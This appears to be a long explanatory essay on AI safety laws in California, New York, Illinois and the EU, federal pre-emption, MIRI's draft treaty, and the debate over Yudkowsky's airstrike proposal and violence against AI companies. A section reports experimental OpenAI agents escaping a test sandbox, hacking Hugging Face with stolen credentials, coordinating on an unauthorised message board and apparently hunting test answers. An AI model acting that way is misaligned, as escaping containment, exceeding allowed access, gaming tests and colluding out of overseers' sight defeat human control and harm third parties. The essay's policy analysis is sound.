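Illinois is the only one of the three that requires an outside audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may read the unredacted documents, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits, and has to publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

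The European Union's AI Act covers smaller models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer then has to test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, guard against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, although developers got two more years for models already on the market. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. According to the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), California makes developers publish details of each model, while under the AI Act similar disclosures go directly to regulators.

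New York's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is small for the companies it applies to. It is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which a developer counts as large, equivalent to $120 for someone who earns $60,000 a year. The original version allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but legislators cut both figures by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The European maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, so it grows with the company. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

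As the game shows, a fine changes a company's behaviour only if it outweighs what the company gains by breaking the rule. A million-dollar fine may well persuade a company to publish a document it has mostly written already, particularly since breaking the rule would also embarrass it. The same fine is unlikely to make a company delay a model that could earn billions. Yet New York sets the same maximum fine for failing to publish a framework as for ignoring an expensive safeguard in it.

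### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law, which lawyers call pre-emption, and it has considered doing so several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, 36 state attorneys general wrote to oppose a similar clause being considered for the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left the clause out.

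President Trump then ordered federal agencies, in Executive Order 14365, to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still has to persuade a court or Congress. By early December 2026, neither had displaced the three state laws. Illinois had passed its law despite the administration's strong opposition.

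The order's supporters object to a patchwork of fifty different rules. So far, state laws for frontier developers differ little, because New York amended its law to resemble California's and Illinois followed both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Few developers would give that up to avoid publishing a framework.

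The states have also left room for federal rules. A developer can meet a state's incident-reporting requirements by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. But after the final version of New York's law passed, the law firm Davis Polk pointed out that no such standard existed. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois blamed Congress and called many of its members "captive to special interests", according to the Springfield Business Journal.

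### Would these laws have changed the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. About 700 agents (copies of the models working with little human direction) attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's report on the state's complaint, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that the agents reached five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the answers to the test.

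SB 53 was already in force, but OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in under it. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke this.

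Nobody died or got hurt, and none of the published accounts suggests damage near a billion dollars, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The agents did get past OpenAI's controls, and the test was meant to provoke hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could argue for a long time about whether this incident qualifies. Lawmakers had earlier narrowed some of these categories to incidents that caused actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. This was probably a mistake. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses to learn about a danger before it kills anyone.

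New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their shorter deadline wouldn't apply to an incident outside it. OpenAI announced this incident itself on 21 July, so a broader duty to report would matter more for incidents that don't make the news. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, when it had publicly disclosed only 27 occasions.

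Rules about releasing models would not have covered the break-in, because the models were still experimental. SB 53 does require a developer's framework to cover internal use, including models that get around oversight, and California could seek up to $1 million if OpenAI failed to follow its own framework. An audit like the one Illinois will require from 2028 might have found that the test environment was poorly isolated, but an annual audit could easily miss something that engineers set up afterwards. A much more specific rule, requiring strong isolation for hacking tests and letting an inspector check it, would have been the most likely to prevent the attack, but none of the three states has one.

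California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. Xinhua describes two grounds for the suit, both of which apply far beyond AI. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state may act against a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta says OpenAI endangered the public and misled it about the company's safety practices. His office argued in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

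He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and hand over any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each of the two defendants to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each undisclosed incident as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total about $270,000. If it instead counted every customer OpenAI misled, the total could be far larger. The order to change practices would probably matter more than either sum.

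OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. The last point may be a reasonable complaint about the lawsuit, but it is also a good argument for regulation. If all the developers have the problem, a rule for all of them makes more sense than asking a judge to write safety requirements for one company after the harm has occurred.

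The aftermath also showed how much outside checking depends on a company's permission. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They studied how the agents had used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack. OpenAI could redact the report, although METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

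METR has since called for independent investigations with much deeper access. Investigators would ask, for example, whether particular training runs had taught the agents to misbehave, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. One reader of METR's findings thought OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for letting outsiders in. The reader wanted OpenAI to grant the kind of access that American crash investigators get, and suggested that if it didn't, a law should require that access after serious incidents.

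### Who shapes the rules?

The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Their support will make some people suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In the usual version, large companies welcome expensive rules because small competitors can't afford to follow them. These laws don't fit that pattern very well, since a startup with revenue below $500 million doesn't need an audit or a framework.

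A more likely danger is that companies get rules so mild that they lose nothing by endorsing them. New York's smaller fines and California's narrower definition of an incident are consistent with this, although they don't show who asked for the changes. Paying auditors regardless of what they find is a useful protection. Letting the state choose the auditor would be a better one, because companies could no longer pick a lenient one.

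Capture also depends on who lobbies, and some advocates think their own side has neglected this. In 2025 an American advocate for AI legislation complained that the field's funders paid for research but gave too little to lobbying. The advocate used public websites and LinkedIn to count people working on AI governance in the United States, and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The ratio was still nearly three to one after a generous allowance for researchers who also do some advocacy.

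The advocate compared this to a building site with five surveyors and one carpenter. A surveyor makes every carpenter more productive, so a site with a thousand carpenters should have one, but when there is only one carpenter, most of the surveyors would do more good by learning carpentry. Similarly, a paper about AI policy achieves little if hardly anyone is available to explain it to legislators.

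The estimate has some weaknesses. The advocate sorted people by job title, made snap judgments about who worked on AI governance and didn't publish the list. The advocate also left out their own group of ten, which most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. A shortage of lobbyists also doesn't prove that funders disliked lobbying, because American tax law limits how much lobbying charities can do and how private foundations can pay for it. Still, the complaint seems right that a few dozen people are very few to set against some of the richest companies in the world, even if the exact ratio is off.

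### A national moratorium on data centres

Some advocates want far more than audits. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes laws on AI's safety and its effects on workers, electricity prices and the environment. The bill would also stop exports of AI hardware to countries without similar protections.

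A data centre is hard to hide, so this would be easier to enforce than most limits on AI. It would slow progress but not stop it, because developers could keep using the data centres they have and would keep finding more efficient ways to train models. If efficiency kept improving at the recent rate that Scott Alexander found, developers could do three times as much each year with the same computers. Progress would probably be slower than that, because researchers need computers to test their ideas.

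The usual objection to such measures is that they would prevent valuable innovations. Critics also say there is too little evidence to justify regulation yet. The California State Assembly acknowledged this objection in its analysis of SB 53, and its reply drew on the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report describes much the same choice between acting too early and acting too late as Amodei had.

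This objection is weak against the state laws, since writing a report is unlikely to delay a cure, but it is serious against a moratorium. If advanced AI would save five million lives a year, a moratorium that delayed it by one year would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. This counts only the roughly eight billion people alive now. Someone who puts the danger at 10% could easily believe that a well-used year would achieve this, but someone who puts it at 0.01% couldn't, because even removing the danger entirely wouldn't be enough.

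That calculation assumes the moratorium lowers the risk, which it might not if other countries carry on. This is the case where the fine applies only to A. If American developers stop and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead and the world would still get dangerous AI, perhaps from less careful companies. A national halt could give rivals a much larger advantage than a transparency law, which gives them very little, and New York's law also applies to foreign developers whose models operate in the state. The ban on exporting hardware would slow rivals down, but China also makes its own chips. People who want a long halt therefore generally want a treaty.

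### MIRI's draft treaty

Researchers at MIRI published a full draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a group of countries that agreed to:

- ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations, and further training of an existing model with more than $10^{23}$;
- monitor runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations;
- move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into facilities that inspectors can monitor;
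- restrict research that would make dangerous AI easier to build.

These limits are much stricter than anything now in force. The ban would begin at a hundredth of the computing power at which California, New York and Illinois ask for reports, and at a tenth of the threshold that PauseAI proposed. The limit on chips is low because small clusters are the easiest to hide. An H100 performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about two years to reach the banned amount. That would give inspectors some time to find a cheat who stayed just below the chip limit.

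The treaty would restrict research because a fixed threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency kept tripling every year, then in a little over four years a run of $10^{24}$ operations could produce a model that takes $10^{26}$ today. But the restrictions on research would be the hardest to verify. Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's electricity use, but a few people can work out a better training method on a whiteboard. The restrictions would also stop scientists from publishing, or even pursuing, some work that is now ordinary.

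A treaty comes closer than a national law to the version of the game in which both developers face the fine, if the important countries join and stay in. Each government would have to believe that inspectors could catch the others breaking the treaty, and that violators would face more than a diplomatic protest. MIRI's draft treaty provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, force against a country that keeps building.

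## Is a treaty enforced by airstrikes on data centres a call for violence?

The idea of defending an AI treaty by force became notorious well before MIRI published its draft. On 29 March 2023 TIME printed an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The investor Marc Andreessen and others described this as a call for violence. It literally was, since airstrikes are violent and Yudkowsky wanted governments to be ready to carry one out. But the phrase usually refers to urging others to attack people, which he did not do.

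### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky had refused to sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too little. He wanted an indefinite moratorium with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down every large cluster of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track all GPUs sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient. He could imagine an exception for AI that worked only on biology, but would drop it if it complicated matters.

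He proposed using force only if intelligence agencies found that a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster. He thought the countries in the agreement should then fear a war less than the cluster, and be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike. He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange. Allied nuclear powers, he thought, should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

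Some readers thought he was proposing to use nuclear weapons. Two days later he explained that he meant the risk that the other country would retaliate with them. He supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and has since pointed out that a conventional missile can destroy a data centre.

People usually paraphrase Yudkowsky as wanting data centres bombed. That describes the act accurately but misrepresents the policy, because it leaves out the treaty and the country that defies it, and makes him sound as if he wants to blow up the data centres that companies run today. Opponents have also put "bombing datacenters", and even "nuking datacenters", in quotation marks as if he had written the words, and he rightly complains that these quotations are fabricated.

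But he didn't specify how many countries would have to join before they could enforce the ban on the rest, who would order a strike, or how certain they would have to be about what was in the building. He didn't even say that diplomacy should be tried first, a condition he spelled out only later. He says TIME gave him one day to write the article, which may explain some of the gaps.

### Lawful and unlawful force

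The day after the article appeared, Yudkowsky defended it by arguing that all politics depends on force. He wrote that people who break a law go to jail, where guards may shoot them if they try to escape, and that getting countries to obey a treaty may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. He cited George Orwell, who thought totalitarian governments hid their brutality behind vague phrases. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who proposes a law should be frank about how much force it may require, so that others can argue that this is too much.

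He still thought there was an important difference between lawful and unlawful force. He gave the example of local rules that stop people building houses. He considers such rules wrong and accepts that the law ultimately backs them with force, but he doesn't endorse shooting the city councillor who enforces them. A gunman who said that the councillor had been violent first would be misusing the word.

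In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay published in April 2026 after the attack on Sam Altman's home, Yudkowsky describes lawful force as predictable and avoidable. It comes from a short list of sources, such as a country or a city, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. Someone who pays their taxes knows that the state won't shoot them for not paying, whereas a bandit offers no such assurance. A predictable law can still be terrible. A peasant who has to hand over two thirds of the harvest suffers an injustice, but at least knows how to stay safe. Yudkowsky wants the law to forbid everyone on Earth, including Altman, from building superintelligence, and he wants Altman to have no violence to fear beyond lawful force.

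This explains well why most people are less frightened by someone who calls for a law than by someone who calls for attacks in the street. It works less well as a defence of states in general. One reader of the essay, who lives in Russia, wrote that some governments make laws so broad that everybody breaks them, so officials can punish anyone they like. Another reader brought up the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought the king in the name of legal norms he had violated, so on this account Parliament, rather than the king, was using force according to known rules.

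Whether a treaty's airstrikes would be lawful in Yudkowsky's sense therefore depends on the treaty's rules, not just on whether an air force carries them out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would let members change the limits on training after the agreement takes effect, with the United States and China as the first members of its governing council. A country outside the council could obey every rule one year and be in breach the next without buying any more chips. Publishing the changes and giving countries reasonable time to comply would mostly solve this.

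### Striking a country that never signed

Treaties normally bind only the countries that join them. A critic of the TIME article wrote that they knew of no treaty that authorised force against a non-member, unless the non-member had attacked a member first, as in NATO's promise of mutual defence. Yudkowsky conceded that his proposal was extraordinary in this respect. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent.

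The critic thought Israel was right to bomb Osirak but pointed out that the strike was illegal and that no treaty had authorised it. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned it at the time. Osirak shows that one country can destroy another's dangerous facility without starting a larger war, at least if the other country has no nuclear weapons, but it doesn't support the idea that such a strike would be lawful.

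Neither of them discussed a legal route through the UN Charter, which allows force in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. The Council can authorise force even against a country that has not signed the treaty, so if North Korea built an illegal data centre, a resolution could make an airstrike legal. But China, France, Russia, the UK and the US can each veto any resolution, so this route would never work against them. Self-defence would also be difficult to argue, because lawyers generally require an attack that has started or is about to start, and a data centre would probably not count as one.

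An alliance could announce its rule years in advance, strike only a country that knowingly ignored it, and still break international law. Such a strike would be predictable and avoidable, which is what Yudkowsky means by "lawful", but a judge would still consider it illegal. He would presumably answer that legality matters less than extinction, which is reasonable if extinction is the alternative. But calling the strike "lawful" isn't enough to reassure people.

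Yudkowsky's more hopeful precedent is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it although they hated each other, and far fewer countries built bombs than pessimists had expected, without a world tyranny. The critic of the TIME article used the same history against him, pointing out that governments had achieved this without a treaty to bomb anyone who built a reactor.

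But the nuclear effort could survive some failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons anyway, and North Korea left it and did the same. If a single superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone, a ban on superintelligence must not fail even once. This is a good reason for Yudkowsky to want stricter enforcement, but it will persuade only people who already share his view of the danger.

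### Threatening a nuclear power

Another critic asked readers to imagine Xi Jinping, convinced that AI would kill everyone, threatening to bomb data centres in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI within six months. The critic put the chance that America would comply at less than 1%, because the government would suspect a bluff and worry that giving in would invite more ultimatums. It would probably speed up its AI research and hide its data centres. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller.

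The critic argued that a treaty makes little difference to the country that refuses to sign it. A world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would also have better options, such as cutting off the country's supply of chips or spending enormous sums on making AI safe.

Yudkowsky gives the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built a data centre that nobody could inspect, he thinks diplomats should tell it sincerely that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries will destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would answer an airstrike with nuclear weapons, since it wouldn't survive the response, but he would support the strike despite that risk.

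The two examples differ mainly in who believes what. In the Xi example, one frightened country threatens an equal that isn't frightened. In Yudkowsky's, the two strongest countries agree and threaten a much weaker one. A threat seems far more likely to work in the second case. Russia, which Yudkowsky also discusses, is the hard case because it has thousands of warheads and might not believe any of the claims about superintelligence.

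How much nuclear risk is worth running depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is. Some invented figures show this. Suppose a nuclear war would kill five billion of the world's eight billion people, and that a certain data centre has a 5% chance of producing a superintelligence. Let $d$ be the chance that this superintelligence would kill everyone, and $q$ the chance that an airstrike would start a nuclear war. The strike then costs fewer lives on average only if

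$5q < 8 \times 0.05 \times d$, or $q < 0.08d$.

Someone who puts the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99% ($d = 0.99$) could accept a nearly 8% chance of nuclear war, while someone who puts it at 10% could accept only 0.8%. The calculation overstates the case for the strike because it assumes that nobody rebuilds the data centre deeper underground. The critic who imagined Xi's ultimatum conceded that the proposal might make sense for someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs, but argued that most people concerned about AI don't share them.

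False intelligence adds to the danger. Governments went to war in Iraq in 2003 over weapons that didn't exist. The same critic suggested that a hostile AI might persuade countries that a rival had a hidden cluster. Data centres are easier to find than laboratories, but satellite photographs don't show what their chips are calculating.

Yudkowsky hopes that stating the threat plainly would mean it never had to be carried out. He thinks wars often start because one side doesn't realise what will make the other side fight, and gives Hitler's invasion of Poland as an example. On one view, Hitler read Britain's polite warnings himself and took them for weakness. A reader countered that Hitler had consulted his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who assured him that the British were bluffing. If the reader is right, Britain's problem was credibility more than politeness, and blunter wording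 might not have helped. With an AI treaty, Russia might likewise understand the alliance's threat but doubt that the alliance would carry it out.

### Was the wording violent?

John Alioto, an AI engineer who has worked with Microsoft and Google, criticised Yudkowsky's language in a debate on Liron Shapira's podcast. The episode, *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, came out a few days after the attack on Altman's home. Alioto blamed only the attacker for that attack, not Yudkowsky or Shapira. He objected that calling for airstrikes is calling for violent acts, even if those acts are legal and morally justified. He thought that someone writing for a readership as large as TIME's should have foreseen that some people would misunderstand, and should have written about a "strong deterrent" or "sufficient enforcement" instead.

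Shapira replied that every serious proposal for a law contains violence somewhere. He compared the threat of airstrikes to a rule that guards may shoot someone who is about to blow up the Hoover Dam. In his view the treaty is the main proposal and the airstrike is a minor detail, and opponents have reversed their importance. He expected that if the major AI powers signed, nobody would dare to build an illegal data centre, so nothing would need to be bombed. He also defended the blunt wording, arguing that if Yudkowsky had asked only for "enforcement", governments might have agreed to a fine of a billion dollars a year, and some country would have paid it and built a superintelligence.

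Alioto accepted that a weak penalty would be useless. When Shapira asked whether "sufficient enforcement" would be acceptable even if it sometimes meant an airstrike, he said yes. This makes his objection to the vocabulary look weak. The airstrike would kill the people in the data centre whatever it was called, and the milder term would give voters a worse idea of what they were supporting, which is what Orwell complained about. Scher and colleagues, for example, write that a coalition could "sufficiently suppress other AI development". This sounds much calmer than an airstrike and leaves readers to guess what the coalition would do to a country that ignored its sanctions.

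Alioto's better objection was that the article set no limits. Shapira kept describing a strike on a country that had broken a treaty, but Yudkowsky had written about a country outside the agreement. Alioto asked what would happen if France declined to sign and filled a building in Paris with GPUs, perhaps for streaming video games. Nothing in the article ruled out an airstrike on Paris or required a vote first. Shapira partly agreed, saying that if only the United States and China had signed, bombing France or Russia would arguably be lawless and far too violent.

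By the end, Shapira and Alioto were mostly disagreeing about a definition. Shapira admitted that one can consistently call any proposal violent if its enforcement could kill people, though he thought this a strange way to talk. Alioto held that violence is violence, whoever commits it. One reader of the TIME article had said much the same about police shootings, and Yudkowsky never denied that his treaty invokes force. The article was a call for violence if the term covers every policy that ends with armed people making someone comply, but then the term also covers much of ordinary criminal law and a politician's support for having an army. The article was not a call for violence if the term means encouraging people to take up weapons on their own initiative.

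The useful criticism is about how many people a strike could kill, on what evidence, and with whose agreement. Even when a government can predict and avoid the use of force, its citizens can't always do so. A trespasser at a dam has at least walked past the warning signs, but a technician on the night shift in a data centre may not know that a foreign alliance has threatened the building, and may have no say in whether the government shuts it down.

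### The same airstrikes in a strategy paper

Two years after the TIME article, a paper by much better-connected writers also discussed attacks on data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described how countries could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

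Hendrycks and his co-authors call their scheme mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A country close to building superintelligence might soon dominate its rivals, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either prospect would give the rivals a strong reason to stop the project. They could begin by spying on it, then sabotage it secretly, then launch open cyberattacks, and as a last resort physically destroy its data centres. If every country expects this, none has much to gain by trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the order of these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a small one for the start of a war. They also suggest building data centres far from cities.

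They deny advocating attacks, and present deterrence largely as a description of what threatened states would do anyway. They are sceptical of moratoriums because armies want many of the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and because countries will break a treaty that nobody can verify or enforce. Yudkowsky's moratorium includes the threat of force, so the objection about enforcement doesn't apply to it.

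| | Yudkowsky in TIME, 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What a state might attack | A GPU cluster in a country outside the agreement | A rival's project that could lead to superintelligence |
| Who would decide | Countries in the agreement, by an unspecified procedure | Any state that feels threatened |
| Steps before an airstrike | None specified | Spying, secret sabotage, open cyberattacks |
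| AI development that could continue | Very little on a large scale | Most of it, short of a bid for superintelligence |

The paper's proposal has a weaker legal basis than Yudkowsky's. He would at least begin with a treaty that restrains the countries enforcing it, whereas under MAIM a single government could attack a nuclear-armed rival because it felt threatened. Alioto's complaint about unilateral strikes on countries that never agreed to a treaty applies to the paper at least as well as to Yudkowsky's article.

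Readers still seem to have found the paper easier to accept, though the evidence is anecdotal and comes mostly from an online discussion of it. One participant, who worked in Washington policy circles, praised it for openly including missile strikes. He said that security officials had long accepted physical attacks as a possible response to cyberattacks, and that in Washington it would be a blunder to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out military force. Another said people had tried to convince him that Yudkowsky's sentence was one of the worst things anyone had done for AI policy, and that their evidence was that opponents had mocked it on Twitter.

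A third participant thought Yudkowsky could have done better by explaining how governments would track chips, reach an agreement and detect cheating. Some of the difference is therefore substantive. A plan with milder steps before the airstrike is a better plan, and one that lets companies continue most of their work gives them much less reason to fight it. That probably explains much of the hostility to the TIME article as a whole.

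It doesn't explain the outrage about the airstrike itself, since both proposals include a strike on a data centre. The framing and the authors' reputations probably mattered more there. Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote for specialists in the familiar language of nuclear strategy, while Yudkowsky wrote for the general public, in an article that also had a passage about a little girl losing a tooth. By 2025 officials were also more used to hearing about AI as a security threat. An experiment that showed people the same policy under different authors' names and in different words could separate these causes.

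MAIM can still be dangerous, even when described in calmer language. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but identifies how it could go wrong if developers protect their projects very well against hacking and other sabotage. The milder steps would then stop working, and a frightened rival would have only missiles left. This is awkward for safety advocates, who have spent years asking companies for that kind of security so that thieves can't steal a dangerous model.

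### If they really believed it, wouldn't they be violent?

For years people have taunted those who fear extinction by saying that if they meant it, they would be bombing AI companies. The argument behind the taunt goes roughly like this:

1. Some advocates believe that AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
2. Anyone who believes this ought to do whatever would make it less likely.
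3. Attacking AI companies or the people who work there would make it less likely.
4. Therefore these advocates ought to attack AI companies or the people who work there.

People use the argument for different purposes. Some conclude that the advocates are insincere, because hardly any of them attack anyone. Others conclude that the belief is dangerous. Yudkowsky mocks people who go further and treat the belief as false because it might lead to violence. This is plainly a fallacy, since whether a machine can kill everyone depends on the machine and not on what a frightened person might do about it. (Whether warnings of extinction do in fact drive people to violence is a separate question, and an empirical one.)

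The word "violence" causes confusion here too. Shapira told Alioto about the writer Sarah Haider, who argues in good faith that someone who thinks the danger is high would naturally call for violence or at least condone it. Alioto agreed that this was "absolutely valid". When Shapira explained that he meant attacks like the one on Altman's house, Alioto, who had apparently still been thinking about airstrikes, rejected the idea categorically.

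The conclusion follows from the premises, so someone who accepts the first premise but rejects the conclusion has to dispute the second or the third.

In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky mostly argues against the third. He argues that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI, its researchers would go to other companies. If one company collapsed, the others would buy its chips. And if a researcher died in an accident the day before an important discovery, somebody else would make it a few months later. An attack works in one place at most, so it can't have the worldwide effect a ban needs. He compares an attacker to the parent of a child with cancer who starts killing puppies, which wouldn't cure the cancer however certain the parent was that the child would die.

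A reader thought the comparison was too easy, because nobody believes that puppies cause cancer, whereas an attacker believes his target helps cause the danger he fears. A closer comparison would be a parent who attacked cigarette smokers. That would still be a terrible idea, but the parent could at least point to a link between smoking and cancer.

Yudkowsky also argues that the taunts show violence doesn't work, because opponents wouldn't provoke people into doing something that hurt the opponents' side. The argument is clever but weak. People often taunt others without calculating the consequences, and a commenter told him that one of the posts he had quoted was a joke by someone making the same point as Yudkowsky.

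### What if a delay is worth something?

Yudkowsky writes that stopping 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, just slightly later. This assumes that nothing useful happens in the extra time. Another reader objected that even a local setback to AI might gain months in which governments could pass laws or researchers could learn how to make AI safe. This objection would be hard for Yudkowsky to dismiss, because the main purpose of his treaty is to gain time.

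Suppose that in each month before superintelligence arrives, there is a 0.5% chance that the world agrees on an effective ban. A two-month delay, whatever its cause, would then raise the chance of survival by about one percentage point, an enormous benefit to someone who expects extinction otherwise. Companies' ability to replace people and buildings shows only that the delay from an attack would be short, and quite possibly zero, which isn't enough to show that the attack would be futile.

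The reply also needs Yudkowsky's second argument, that attacks frighten and offend the people whose support a treaty would need. If an attack cuts the chance of an effective ban from 20% to 18%, it has lost two percentage points to gain one. Attacks could also lead companies and governments to hide more of their work from inspectors and journalists. One reader added that AI is now a military priority, so anyone trying to stop it by force would eventually face the armed forces of the United States and China, which looks harder than passing a law.

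With the backlash included, the futility reply is probably right. But it now depends on a forecast about public opinion, and a desperate person could make a different forecast. If the attack lowered the chance of a ban only from 20% to 19.5%, the invented calculation would favour attacking. An argument against killing that depends on these estimates offers little protection against somebody who gets them wrong.

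### Why the moral reply doesn't depend on delay

The moral reply is that the second premise is false. People may not do just anything to make a catastrophe less likely, and they may not try to burn or shoot someone. A surgeon would be wrong to kill a healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients, and nearly everyone agrees, even though they can see that more people would live. Likewise, somebody who rejects the second premise can judge an attack wrong without knowing whether it would delay AI by two months or two years.

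Some of Yudkowsky's readers were uneasy that he had spent so much of his essay on why terrorism wouldn't work. One observed that most people want to hear simply that terrorism is wrong, and become nervous when a speaker offers a long calculation instead, because someone who relies on calculations might one day reach a different answer. Yudkowsky thought that some people would accept a moral argument and others wouldn't, but that the argument from futility could reach both groups. When someone asked whether he meant that terrorism would be worthwhile if it worked, he said no and linked to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which argues that people deceive themselves so easily about when the ends justify the means that they should keep to rules such as the one against murder even when breaking them seems right.

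That rule applies especially well to anyone tempted to attack an AI company. The attacker would have to be right that AI will kill everyone, that this target matters, that the attack will cause a delay, that the delay will be useful and that the backlash will be small. They would also be checking all of this alone. People have been just as certain about abortion and animal farming. If certainty were enough to justify an attack, their attacks would be justified too, and nobody who worked on anything controversial would be safe.

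Some commenters weren't satisfied, and one argued that people have a right to defend themselves against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone if the state gives them no other recourse. Most legal systems do allow a person to use force to protect others, but only against an immediate threat and when there is no reasonable alternative. A programmer asleep at home isn't an immediate threat. Campaigning for the Sanders and Casar bill or MIRI's own treaty is also still an alternative, even though neither seems likely to become law soon.

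The moral reply creates a difficulty for anyone who also supports the airstrike. A bomb on a data centre might kill a night-shift technician who is as innocent as the surgeon's visitor. A strict pacifist would reject both the bomb and the attack on the programmer, but everybody else needs a reason to permit one and forbid the other. Yudkowsky's reason is that an alliance would publish its rule, warn the country and give it every chance to comply. Those safeguards can justify a strike only if they are real. An alliance that bombed Paris without warning, on the basis of one intelligence report, would have nearly as weak a defence as the man with the petrol bomb. It therefore matters a great deal that Yudkowsky left most of the safeguards out in 2023.

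## What protests, threats and attacks have there been?

Almost everyone who campaigns against AI because they fear human extinction has done so peacefully. The most serious violence was on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old man who had written about "our impending extinction" threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Nobody was injured.

Other people have attacked AI buildings for reasons that have little to do with extinction, such as how much electricity a data centre would use. News reports often treat all of this as one backlash against AI, which makes the people who fear extinction look more violent than they have been.

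### Why Stop AI broke away from PauseAI

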